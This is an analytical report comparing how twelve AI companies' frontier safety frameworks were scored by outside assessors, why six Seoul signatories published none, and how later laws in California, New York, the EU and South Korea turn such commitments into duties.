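G42 overtook Google DeepMind on governance alone. It scored 90 per cent for its governance board, the only committee of its kind that the researchers found, and 90 per cent for promising annual external audits. Together these contributed almost 15 of its 38 points. Google DeepMind scored 0 and 10 per cent on the same criteria. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also made its governance harder to follow by replacing the three internal councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function", so Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for advice and challenge.

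Cohere scored 75 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies, for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, which the others mostly neglected. Its whole framework is organised around that idea, but the criterion is worth only 0.6 per cent of the total, so Cohere gained less than half a percentage point.

### How much risk is acceptable?

SaferAI also graded how well each company defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. One of the study's examples is a less than 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. No company stated a tolerance this precise, and all twelve scored under 25 per cent. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16. Magic scored 9, Anthropic and G42 each scored 7, Google DeepMind scored 4, and Naver and Cohere each scored 3.

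OpenAI, for example, doesn't say what probability of severe harm it would accept. Its definition of severe harm covers events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people, and economic losses that run into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Two companies could use that definition and the same capability threshold, yet one might release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm while the other required the chance to be no more than 1 in 100,000.

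The smaller signatories were hardly worse than the leaders here, perhaps because nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry has two different problems. AI companies could now adopt the risk committees and auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had, but the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. That makes Magic's failure to name a person who approves releases harder to excuse than its lack of a numerical risk tolerance.

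### Grades that include conduct

SaferAI and METR looked only at what companies had written. The watchdog The Midas Project also checked whether companies had kept their promise. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced on 19 February 2025, assessed whether each of the sixteen original signatories, which did not include Magic, had publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments by 10 February. It also graded the quality of the policies and, where there was evidence, their implementation.

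Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F. The watchdog considered risk thresholds vague and incomplete throughout the group, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. Its announcement doesn't give the grades of Naver, G42 or Cohere, but METR also counted six of the original sixteen signatories with no safety framework for severe risks: IBM, Samsung and four smaller signatories. If those are the six that failed, Naver, G42 and Cohere all scored above an F.

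The letter grades are more useful than the watchdog's count of ten companies that fell short, because the count groups Meta with Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives much more weight to conduct. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks. The others include the tests companies have run, the harm their products have caused and how they treat whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in each domain from A to F, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

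The assessment graded two smaller signatories that had published no framework by the Paris deadline, but it didn't grade Magic, Naver, G42 or Cohere. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Mistral came last with 0.33, an overall F. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came fifth with 0.88, a D-. Anthropic came first with only 2.66, a C+.

Mistral came last, with an F in five of the six domains and a D- in the other, information sharing. Its lack of a framework only partly explains this result. If the domains count about equally, raising its framework grade to Google DeepMind's C would have added about a third of a point to its total, and it would probably still have failed.

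The panel gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks and Mistral an F, although neither company had published a framework. The institute explains that Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation and not the company's own leadership on safety, so the D- is little evidence about any safety plan Z.ai has written for itself. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had given Zhipu a failing grade overall, with the caveat that it scored companies on norms such as self-governance, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

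### How far do the rankings agree?

Ranking the twelve companies by how many of METR's components their frameworks include gives a similar order to SaferAI's, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the METR count doesn't separate the companies at the top, because six have all nine components. Those six companies' SaferAI totals range from 18 per cent for Microsoft to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

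Magic is the main exception. Its policy has more of METR's components than those of xAI (six) and Nvidia (five), but SaferAI scored Magic at 11 per cent and the other two at 16 per cent each. Both results fit Magic's policy, which mentions most of the expected subjects but often only as illustrations or as measures that Magic "might" take.

METR and SaferAI sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same document. METR credits OpenAI with a rule on the timing of evaluations, while SaferAI gave it 0 per cent for evaluation frequency. METR counts statements about when tests happen, such as before release, whereas SaferAI wanted a regular schedule, which Naver had and OpenAI's newer framework lacked.

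All the assessors rank Anthropic first or joint first, but their agreement is not entirely independent. The Future of Life Institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so both start from a similar idea of what a good framework contains. They still disagree about Meta, whose framework SaferAI scored one point above Google DeepMind's, while the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Stelling and colleagues also cite a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall and Meta 5 per cent. They attribute such differences to their own focus on written commitments, since the other assessors also consider research and published test results.

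Small differences between SaferAI's scores mean very little. The main table gives G42 a total of 24 per cent and 38 for governance, but the detailed appendix gives 25 and 42. Inconsistent scores for one criterion, internal audit, are enough to explain the discrepancy. G42 scores 10 per cent for it in one passage, 25 in another and 50 in the appendix, and a drop from 50 to 10 takes four points off governance and one off the total. Magic, Naver and Cohere are only three points apart, so SaferAI's ranking of them is much less certain than the gap between them and G42.

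### Do the criteria favour large companies?

A checklist with 65 criteria favours long documents, because every missing subject scores zero. Amazon got the best score for protecting model weights, 74 per cent, partly because it spent nearly three pages on its security systems and named its encryption standards. A start-up that rents servers from Amazon may benefit from much of the same protection but score far lower because its framework doesn't describe it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good internal practices and a brief document could score below one with worse practices and a fuller document.

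The governance criteria also suit large organisations. They include an executive risk officer, a management risk committee, a central risk function, an internal audit team and a board committee, all of which a bank with 50,000 employees needs. A start-up with 50 employees would struggle to fill these posts without using people who also build the product.

One way to test this objection is to leave out governance and average the other three dimensions.

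| Company | Total | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Magic | 11% | 11% |
| Cohere | 8% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |

Magic's score doesn't change, so a bias towards corporate committees can't explain its low score. Anthropic, G42 and Naver depended most on their governance scores. Google DeepMind moves back above G42, and Cohere moves narrowly above Naver.

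A better objection on Magic's behalf is that SaferAI wanted companies to specify their safeguards in advance, while Magic deliberately postponed most of that work until its models were more capable. This can be a sensible plan, and METR's template for developers behind the frontier also postpones the expensive measures. Because SaferAI applied the same criteria to every company, however weak its models, part of Magic's 8 per cent for treatment reflects its decision to wait. But the postponement doesn't excuse everything, because it takes very little effort to write down who will approve a release or how staff can report a problem.

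The leading companies also had more time to learn from criticism, because SaferAI compared Magic's and Naver's 2024 texts with a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and a September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. However, Google DeepMind made its wording vaguer during that time.

### G42 and its advisers

SaferAI disclosed that it "contributed to the process of writing" G42's framework. The disclosure appears in two one-sentence footnotes, one beside the list of companies and one beside the overall results. SaferAI didn't say in either footnote how much it contributed, whether G42 paid for the help, or whether the people who advised G42 also scored the framework.

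This connection could have helped G42 even if every score was honest. An adviser recommends the practices it believes in and later rewards them as an assessor, so G42 would do well partly because it had seen something close to the marking scheme. The scorers might also have read ambiguous passages more kindly. For example, SaferAI gave G42 90 per cent, the highest score of the twelve, for setting security goals to match its danger thresholds, although G42's two highest security levels have almost the same goal. Google DeepMind used RAND's published security levels and explained its choices, but got 75 per cent.

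Some evidence suggests that SaferAI did not favour G42. It gave G42 0 for naming the owners of particular risks, for board oversight and for risk culture. It gave differing scores for G42's internal audits, one of them very low. SaferAI also published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check them.

None of the other assessments provides a good independent check on G42. METR has its own connection with the company, and the Future of Life Institute didn't grade it. The Midas Project graded it but left the result out of its announcement.

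G42's lead over the other three smaller signatories is probably real. Its true total would be below Magic's only if SaferAI had given G42 more than double the score it deserved. G42's lead over Google DeepMind is much less certain, because it is only four points and depends on governance promises that SaferAI did not check were being kept.

On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues say the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when they face less pressure to carry them out.

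## What did Mistral and the other signatories without a framework do instead?

They mostly kept releasing models. Mistral AI also built moderation tools and signed a European code of practice, and Zhipu signed a set of Chinese safety commitments. According to METR, neither company had published a safety framework by December 2025, and nor had MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Inflection AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026. Zhipu confirmed this when the institute asked, but Mistral didn't answer its survey.

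### Mistral AI

Eight days after signing the commitments, Mistral released Codestral, a model for writing code. It announced at least nine more models on its blog before the Paris summit, including Large 2 in July 2024, Pixtral Large in November and Small 3 on 30 January 2025. On 6 February, the day G42 published its framework, Mistral launched a new version of its chatbot, Le Chat.

In November 2024, Mistral introduced a moderation service, which was the nearest thing to a safety announcement in those months. Such a service can help a business keep abuse out of its chatbot, but it doesn't commit Mistral to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or to withhold a model that can.

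Mistral took the same approach in August 2026 with Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026), developers write their policies as ordinary questions, and Shieldstral outputs yes or no. A pharmacy could use it to check whether its chatbot's reply explains how to make a poison. But Shieldstral only protects products whose developers choose to install it, and someone who downloads one of Mistral's other models to learn how to make a poison has no reason to install it.

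Mistral had listed no safety framework on its blog by 24 August 2026, and it has said little about why. The Future of Life Institute writes that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI, but this is the institute's judgement, not a reason Mistral gave.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This might have led Mistral to produce a framework, but the code asks for one only for models with "systemic risk". This "Safety and Security Framework" should include risk levels based on measurable capabilities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes models with systemic risk as the most advanced on the EU market, and its examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

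Mistral may have decided that none of its models qualifies. Or it may have written a framework and kept it private, since the European code has signatories report on their models to the EU's AI Office. A private framework might satisfy the code, but Mistral promised at Seoul to publish its framework.

### Zhipu

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-4-Plus three months after signing, and its flagship model by mid-2026 was GLM-5. The Future of Life Institute asked the Seoul signatories in its survey how far they had got with their frameworks, and Z.ai chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that option, so the "(yet)" does not commit Z.ai to publishing one.

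Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who build classifiers and try to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). In the survey, the institute also invited companies to list teams doing longer-term safety research, and Z.ai listed none.

Z.ai also said that the released version of its latest flagship model was the one that went through the final safety evaluations, whereas Google DeepMind reported very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. This is a point in Z.ai's favour, but Z.ai hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made it hold the model back.

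Another question was whether each company had a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence. Z.ai said it had an internal plan but hadn't published it because the field was changing quickly and there were "still many uncertainties". The same concern could explain its missing safety framework, though Z.ai was answering about a different document. It would be a weak excuse, because OpenAI published an unfinished framework and revised it later.

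### MiniMax, 01.AI and the paper on China

When MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, 01.AI had already released Yi-Lightning in October 2024, and MiniMax had published the weights of MiniMax-01 in January 2025. They had little time to write a framework before the Paris summit, but by June 2026 that no longer explained much of the delay. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which first appeared in November 2025, still reported in its June 2026 version that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

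According to the paper, the problem isn't specific to China, since five of the eight signatories it counts as failing are from elsewhere. It also reports that seventeen Chinese companies signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. In July 2025, five more companies signed, and the commitments gained a clause on the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", which the paper interprets as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

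The Future of Life Institute lists Z.ai among the signatories of a separate set of commitments, which overlap with the Seoul text on testing and ask companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines". But the institute includes these commitments only for reference and doesn't count them as a company's own framework.

Chinese regulation doesn't make up for the lack of a framework either. Providers of many public AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk in areas such as discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. The paper concludes that rules like these mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A company could probably satisfy them without testing whether its model helps a novice grow a pathogen.

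Some models are still tested for dangerous abilities. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. This is close to what a Seoul signatory should measure, but Zhipu has published no threshold to compare the result with.

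DeepSeek, which didn't sign at Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. MiniMax or 01.AI may have done something similar. A survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluations.

The paper argues that safety frameworks would fit China's existing emergency system well. Chinese law divides the response to an emergency into four phases:

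1. Prevention and preparedness would include capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them.
2. Monitoring and early warning would include regular dangerous capability evaluations.
3. Response and rescue would include suspending access to a dangerous model.
4. Recovery and reconstruction would include an investigation of what went wrong.

A framework mainly serves the first two phases. The paper compares this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit deaths. It recommends that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to have frameworks.

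In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, such as making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could have adapted it, much as smaller Western companies could adapt METR's template.

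### The Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection AI

The Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon 3 models with open weights in December 2024. The largest had 10 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, so the institute probably had the strongest case of the six that it was far from the frontier. It could have made that case in a two- or three-page framework that also gave the scores at which it would begin serious testing.

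In March 2024, before Inflection AI signed the commitments, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to business customers. It released Inflection 3.0 for them in October. Inflection isn't mainly an open-weight developer, so it could still block a dangerous request or withdraw a faulty model after release. The other five have all released the weights of some of their models.

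### Why open weights need a threshold before release

The table shows what a developer can do if it discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model.

| Response | Model that runs on the developer's servers | Model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Block dangerous requests | The developer can add a filter for every user | Each user decides whether to install the filter |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can monitor requests | The developer can't see how people use their copies |
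| Retrain the model to refuse | Everyone gets the new version | The old version remains in circulation |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can end access | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |

A developer of open-weight models therefore has to find out before release whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also has to test a version without the usual safety training, as Anthropic's 2024 policy required. A chatbot that refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with a weapon gives some protection while it runs on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, the important measure is how much help the model gives when it complies.

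The test also needs a safety margin, because other people may improve the model after its release. Anthropic informally estimates that such improvements amount to a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, outsiders would use up the sixfold margin in Google DeepMind's first framework in ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.6 years, or about 20 months. The estimate describes the whole field, and a single model may improve more slowly. But a developer that discovers after 20 months that the margin is gone can only apply what it learned to its next model.

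Releasing weights is not always reckless. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer than closed ones because many people could examine them and because they prevented a concentration of power. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A company could hold either position and still set a threshold, since it could publish any model that fell below it.

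Meta's framework shows that a developer of open-weight models can write one. Meta originally wrote "Do not release" for a model at the framework's "high" threshold. In April 2026, it replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations", according to the Future of Life Institute. The new rule is much weaker for open-weight models because users can remove many of the mitigations.

Mistral has the most to gain from writing a framework, because it keeps publishing the weights of new models, including Medium 3.5 in 2026. Readers could then see what Mistral had tested before that release and which result would have stopped it.

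### Why didn't they publish?

The simplest defence for having no framework is that the company has no frontier models. This fits the Technology Innovation Institute fairly well, though that is an inference from the size of its models. It conflicts with how Mistral AI describes itself. Mistral says it was founded to put "frontier AI in everyone's hands", and in the Medium 3.5 model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, it calls the model "frontier-class". These are marketing phrases, and Medium 3.5 may not be a frontier model in the sense of the Seoul commitments, but Mistral can hardly use the word to attract customers and then reject it to avoid a safety commitment.

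Mistral may not have published a framework because its leaders oppose thresholds for catastrophic risk, if the Future of Life Institute has described their views correctly. This too is an inference, and Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code, which each ask for such thresholds. Disagreement also needn't prevent publication, since Cohere thought the catastrophic risks were speculative and published a framework that said so, which gave critics a stated position to dispute.

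Inflection lost most of its staff two months before it signed the commitments, so its managers knew how few people they had when they promised a framework. This weakens the otherwise reasonable guess that Inflection didn't publish one because its business changed.

A lack of staff is a plausible explanation for other companies as well. Mistral hired its 100th employee only on 30 September 2024, four months before the deadline. MiniMax and Zhipu were losing money when they applied to list their shares in Hong Kong. Osawa's *Two IPO-Bound AI Model Developers Reveal Their Losses* presents their filings as evidence of the hardship facing smaller AI firms with no older, profitable business to support them.

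A staff shortage is a better excuse for not running expensive evaluations than for not publishing a document. Z.ai took part in a 34-question survey about its safety practices, which must have taken some of the effort needed to write a short framework. Mistral published an environmental study in July 2025 and a "European AI playbook" in April 2026, so it evidently had people who could write about policy. Nothing on its blog suggests that it tried to write a framework and ran out of time.

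None of the six companies faced a penalty. The UK government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories when neither had a framework, and the update log on its page records no removals. Companies that missed the deadline kept the credit for having signed. The Midas Project criticised Mistral by name nine days after the deadline, and its programme manager, Jimmy Pham, said that governments and civil society had to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they didn't keep. Mistral still had no public framework sixteen months later.

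This is also an inference, since no company is likely to admit that it broke a promise because nobody would punish it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Naver and G42 faced no penalty either and published frameworks anyway. Those two had apparently decided that a framework was worth having. But a company that doubted the risks or had more urgent work could skip writing one with almost no consequences, and that probably explains more of the six cases than a shortage of money or staff.

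## Were the frameworks carried out, revised or overtaken by law?

In July 2026, Naver replaced its framework with one about consumer services that no longer mentions loss of control. G42 published the transparency report it had promised, but the report gave no threshold test results for any model, and no external review is publicly known. Magic and Cohere apparently still relied on their first versions in December 2025. Laws in Europe, the United States and South Korea have made parts of the Seoul commitments mandatory, but the smaller signatories mostly train models too small for the strictest rules to apply.

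Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The *Second key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report written by independent experts, notes that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed". A company that has published no results may have done nothing, or may have kept its work private.

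### Naver moves from models to services

NAVER (2026) published version 2.0 of its framework on 7 July. The new version keeps very little of the structure of the 2024 version, which NAVER now calls a "Beta".

| Subject | 2024 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework covers | AI systems, sorted by how advanced they are | AI services, which may combine several models |
| Loss of control | One of the two main risks | Not mentioned |
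| Biochemical weapons | Example of misuse | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation schedule | Every three months for frontier systems, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Continuing evaluations, with no fixed interval |
| Strictest response | "Do not deploy" | Impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards |
| Outside experts | No promised role in checking models or decisions | Advice on evaluations and important decisions |

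Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is adding AI to many services, such as search and shopping, and the same model can create different risks in each. Second, its services now often combine several models, including some from other companies, so checking one model at a time may miss problems. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026).

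These are good reasons to add rules for services, since a language model that is harmless in a search box could cost people money as a shopping agent that misreads what they want. But the reasons don't explain why Naver stopped covering loss of control. The company could review its shopping agent and still test whether the underlying model tries to copy itself. Naver notes in version 2.0 that AI services are starting to reason and act autonomously within limits that users set, which makes loss of control more relevant than it was in 2024.

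The Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish the changes with reasons. Naver did this for its new approach, but it doesn't disclose in version 2.0 that it dropped one of the two main risks in its 2024 framework. It writes only that it is "building on the misuse risks" in the earlier framework.

### What Naver's new matrix does

Version 2.0 sorts risks into nine categories by who might suffer (users, other members of society or the "AI service ecosystem") and what they might lose (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). A chatbot that helped someone make a weapon would presumably fall under the physical safety of members of society, so the new framework doesn't exclude such dangers, though it doesn't name them.

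An impact matrix then determines the response:

| Kind of service | Impact | Naver's rating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special domain | High | High risk | Impact assessment before launch, then continuing evaluations |
| Special domain | Low | Notable risk | Suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain | High | Notable risk | Suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use | Low | Low risk | Basic measures, then fixes after launch |

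In 2024, Naver gave making biochemical weapons as an example of a special use. Version 2.0 of its framework defines the special domain as areas of "High-Impact AI" under the AI Basic Act, such as healthcare, hiring and lending. A general-purpose chatbot therefore can't receive the highest rating, regardless of its capabilities.

Under the 2024 matrix, a cautious team would have withheld the chatbot described earlier, which helped novices through a pathogen protocol, until it had better safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same team could rate the chatbot's impact as high, but it would still count only as a notable risk and need safety measures "suited to the service context". Naver uses its evaluations to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't publish the standards or promise to withhold a service that fails.

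Naver's governance has improved. In March 2026, it created an AI Safety Center in the department of its chief corporate responsibility officer. The first of three layers is the teams that run the services, which follow the centre's guidance. The second is the centre and the existing risk management working group, and the third is the board or its risk management committee, which makes the final decisions. Naver says the centre is independent, and at least its staff don't run the products they assess. But Naver still doesn't list the problems that the second layer must take to the board.

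There is some evidence that Naver uses the new process. Lee reports that the company applied its consultation procedure, CHEC 2.0, to a service called AI Tab from design to launch. There is less evidence about the old process. If Naver had a frontier system throughout the two years between the versions, it should have carried out eight quarterly evaluations for loss of control. Version 2.0 contains no results from them and no indication of whether any took place.

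Naver has also reissued the 2024 document. The copy on its website still has the original publication date but lists the AI Safety Center as the manager, although the center didn't exist until almost two years later. This change is harmless, but the document has no change log, so a reader can't tell whether Naver altered anything else.

Version 2.0 of Naver's document is a sensible policy for consumer products, as Samsung's is, but it doesn't identify any catastrophic danger or set a limit for one. If METR applied the standard it used for Samsung and IBM, it might no longer count Naver's document as a safety framework for severe risks.

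### G42's first transparency report

G42 planned to introduce its framework in three phases, starting in February 2025. Its October 2025 transparency report doesn't mention the phases, but it describes much of the work planned for them.

| Phase | Planned work | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First six months, to August 2025 | Governance structures, basic security and definitions of capabilities | Committees described, but the highest body only "ready to actively engage" |
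| Six to twelve months, to February 2026 | Wider safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring | Red-teaming required; continuous monitoring still being introduced |
| From February 2026 | Continuous improvement, new safety technology and outside collaboration | Not yet due |

G42 appears to have been slightly behind schedule. Its Executive Council had terms of reference but apparently hadn't started work two months after the first phase should have ended. G42 also described a two-year plan with 23 initiatives, including external audits. Many were under way and the rest were scheduled, but G42 didn't say what stage each had reached.

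Other parts of the report are more concrete. G42 had set up a repository to record every model it develops, from the design phase onwards, along with all risk assessments and tests, and had trained 92 per cent of its full-time employees in AI risks and ethics. It also checks AI systems from outside suppliers using more than forty questions, and doesn't buy a system if it can't see enough of the risks.

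G42 assesses each project before development begins. If a committee considers the risk too high and the team can't reduce it, "the project does not proceed". This is firmer than the framework's rule that deployment "must be restricted" when safeguards are inadequate. But the assessment relies on predictions of the model's capabilities, since there is no model to test yet. G42 also allows temporary exceptions to its Responsible AI Policy if a business leader gets approval in advance. It is unclear from the report whether the rules for frontier models are also open to exceptions.

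The report's main weakness is its lack of results. In February 2025, G42 promised a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments", and Finance Middle East repeated the promise. The October report explains how the company assesses risks but doesn't include a completed assessment. Its most detailed examples are rankings of clinical language models and of models that write Arabic. These are useful, but G42's thresholds are for biological weapons and hacking, and the report gives no score, reference model or conclusion for either.

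It would have helped if G42 had published even two sentences naming its most capable model, giving that model's score on a biology benchmark, and comparing it with the score of another company's model that evaluations had placed clearly below the threshold. G42 promised in its framework to run such benchmark tests on its own models, so it should already have had at least its own model's score.

G42 promised yearly external reviews, the first due by February 2026. An undated copy of its *Publications* page lists nothing newer than the October 2025 transparency report, and no account of a review turned up elsewhere. However, G42 did not promise to publish the reviews, so a private one could have met the commitment. The company also intends to update its transparency report annually. The first appeared on 7 October 2025, so the second was only just falling due in early October 2026.

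### Magic and Cohere

Much of what Magic promised happens in private. It should have sent its board about nine quarterly reports between July 2024 and October 2026, but nobody outside the company would normally see them. No LiveCodeBench score, dangerous capability result or revised policy from Magic has turned up.

Magic's recent work makes the missing score more important. If the large model it trained in July 2026 passed the coding trigger, Magic should have added dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before training the next one in September, because that training would probably count as "substantial further model development". But the July model may have scored below the trigger, or Magic may have revised its policy without announcing it. Publishing the score and the current policy would show whether Magic followed its policy.

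Cohere described its framework as "the first published version" and promised to update it as its practices developed, but gave no date. METR used updated frameworks from several other companies in its December 2025 comparison but still quoted Cohere's first version. Cohere may have revised the framework since then.

The open release of Command A+ in May 2026 was an obvious occasion for a second version. In the first version, Cohere had promised to publish documentation covering its models' capabilities, evaluation results and limitations, but the model card for the compressed Command A+ had no safety results. Cohere could argue that "evaluation results" meant measures of performance, or it may have published safety results elsewhere, but customers and other users would reasonably expect to find them on the card.

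### How the laws turn promises into duties

California's SB 53 comes closest to making the Seoul commitments compulsory. In the passages METR quotes, a "large frontier developer" must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must cover thresholds, the use of outside assessors and internal governance. The developer must review it every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any significant change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

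Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't "comply with" its own framework breaks the law, whereas a company that ignored its Seoul framework faced only embarrassment. Naver's version 2.0 wouldn't satisfy SB 53 because it doesn't describe thresholds for catastrophic risk. G42's framework would do better, but the company would have to publish the results missing from its transparency report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define at least one level of risk that the model hasn't reached. Every twelve months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt, they must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must also explain each revision in a change log. Under that rule, Naver would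 have had to explain why it dropped loss of control from its framework.

The EU code has weaker publication requirements. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report to the government. It doesn't require them to publish a framework.

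### Who has to comply?

All four laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the strictest treatment.

| Law | Training computation | Revenue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ calculations | No test | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, duty to publish a framework | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in the previous year | January 2026 |
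| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in the previous year | January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, duties for very large systems | At least 10²⁶, with further conditions | No test | January 2026 |

The EU figure creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below the figure if its abilities or reach justify this. In California, a developer that passes 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. New York originally used the cost of computation as its test, but switched to revenue when it amended its act to match California's.

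Few companies publish how much computation they use, but it can be estimated. By a standard approximation, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10²⁴, calculations.

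| Model | Approximate training computation | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's July 2026 model | 1.9 × 10²⁴ (Magic's figure) | 19% | 2% |
| Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 4% |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 7% |
| Inflection AI's Inflection-2 | About 10²⁵ (Inflection's figure) | About 100% | About 10% |

Mistral and Cohere haven't published how many tokens they used for training, so it is harder to tell which thresholds their models passed. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and would have reached the EU figure of 10²⁵ calculations after about 13.5 trillion tokens. Cohere's Command A, with 111 billion parameters, would have needed about 15 trillion. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Mistral Large 2 and Command A could both plausibly be above the EU figure. They are very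 unlikely to have reached 10²⁶, which would have taken ten times as many tokens.

None of the smaller signatories seems likely to have to publish a framework under the California or New York laws. Naver earns well over $500 million a year, and G42 probably does too, but neither appears to have trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations. Magic is based in California, but its July model used about 52 times fewer. Most of the others would probably fail the revenue test as well.

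The EU act is the law most likely to cover some of the smaller signatories. Mistral is the most likely to be covered, followed by Cohere, and Zhipu could pass the act's threshold with a model only 50% larger than GLM-5. Inflection-2 was borderline, but it dates from 2023, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including those based elsewhere. Its exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, so Mistral couldn't avoid the duties for such a model by publishing its weights.

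Mistral and Cohere were also the only smaller Seoul signatories on the list of EU code signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. Signing doesn't mean that either has a model with systemic risk, because many companies without one signed too. For those companies, the relevant chapters are the ones on transparency and copyright. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the act and show its compliance in another way.

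In South Korea, Naver is probably below the AI Basic Act's threshold for very large systems, but other parts of the act cover its services. The act requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI, and sets extra duties for high-impact uses. Naver's new framework follows these provisions closely, including in the special domain of its matrix and its notices about realistic AI-generated content. The law may therefore have contributed to Naver's shift away from catastrophic risks, since it gave the company immediate duties for its services but probably none for its largest models.

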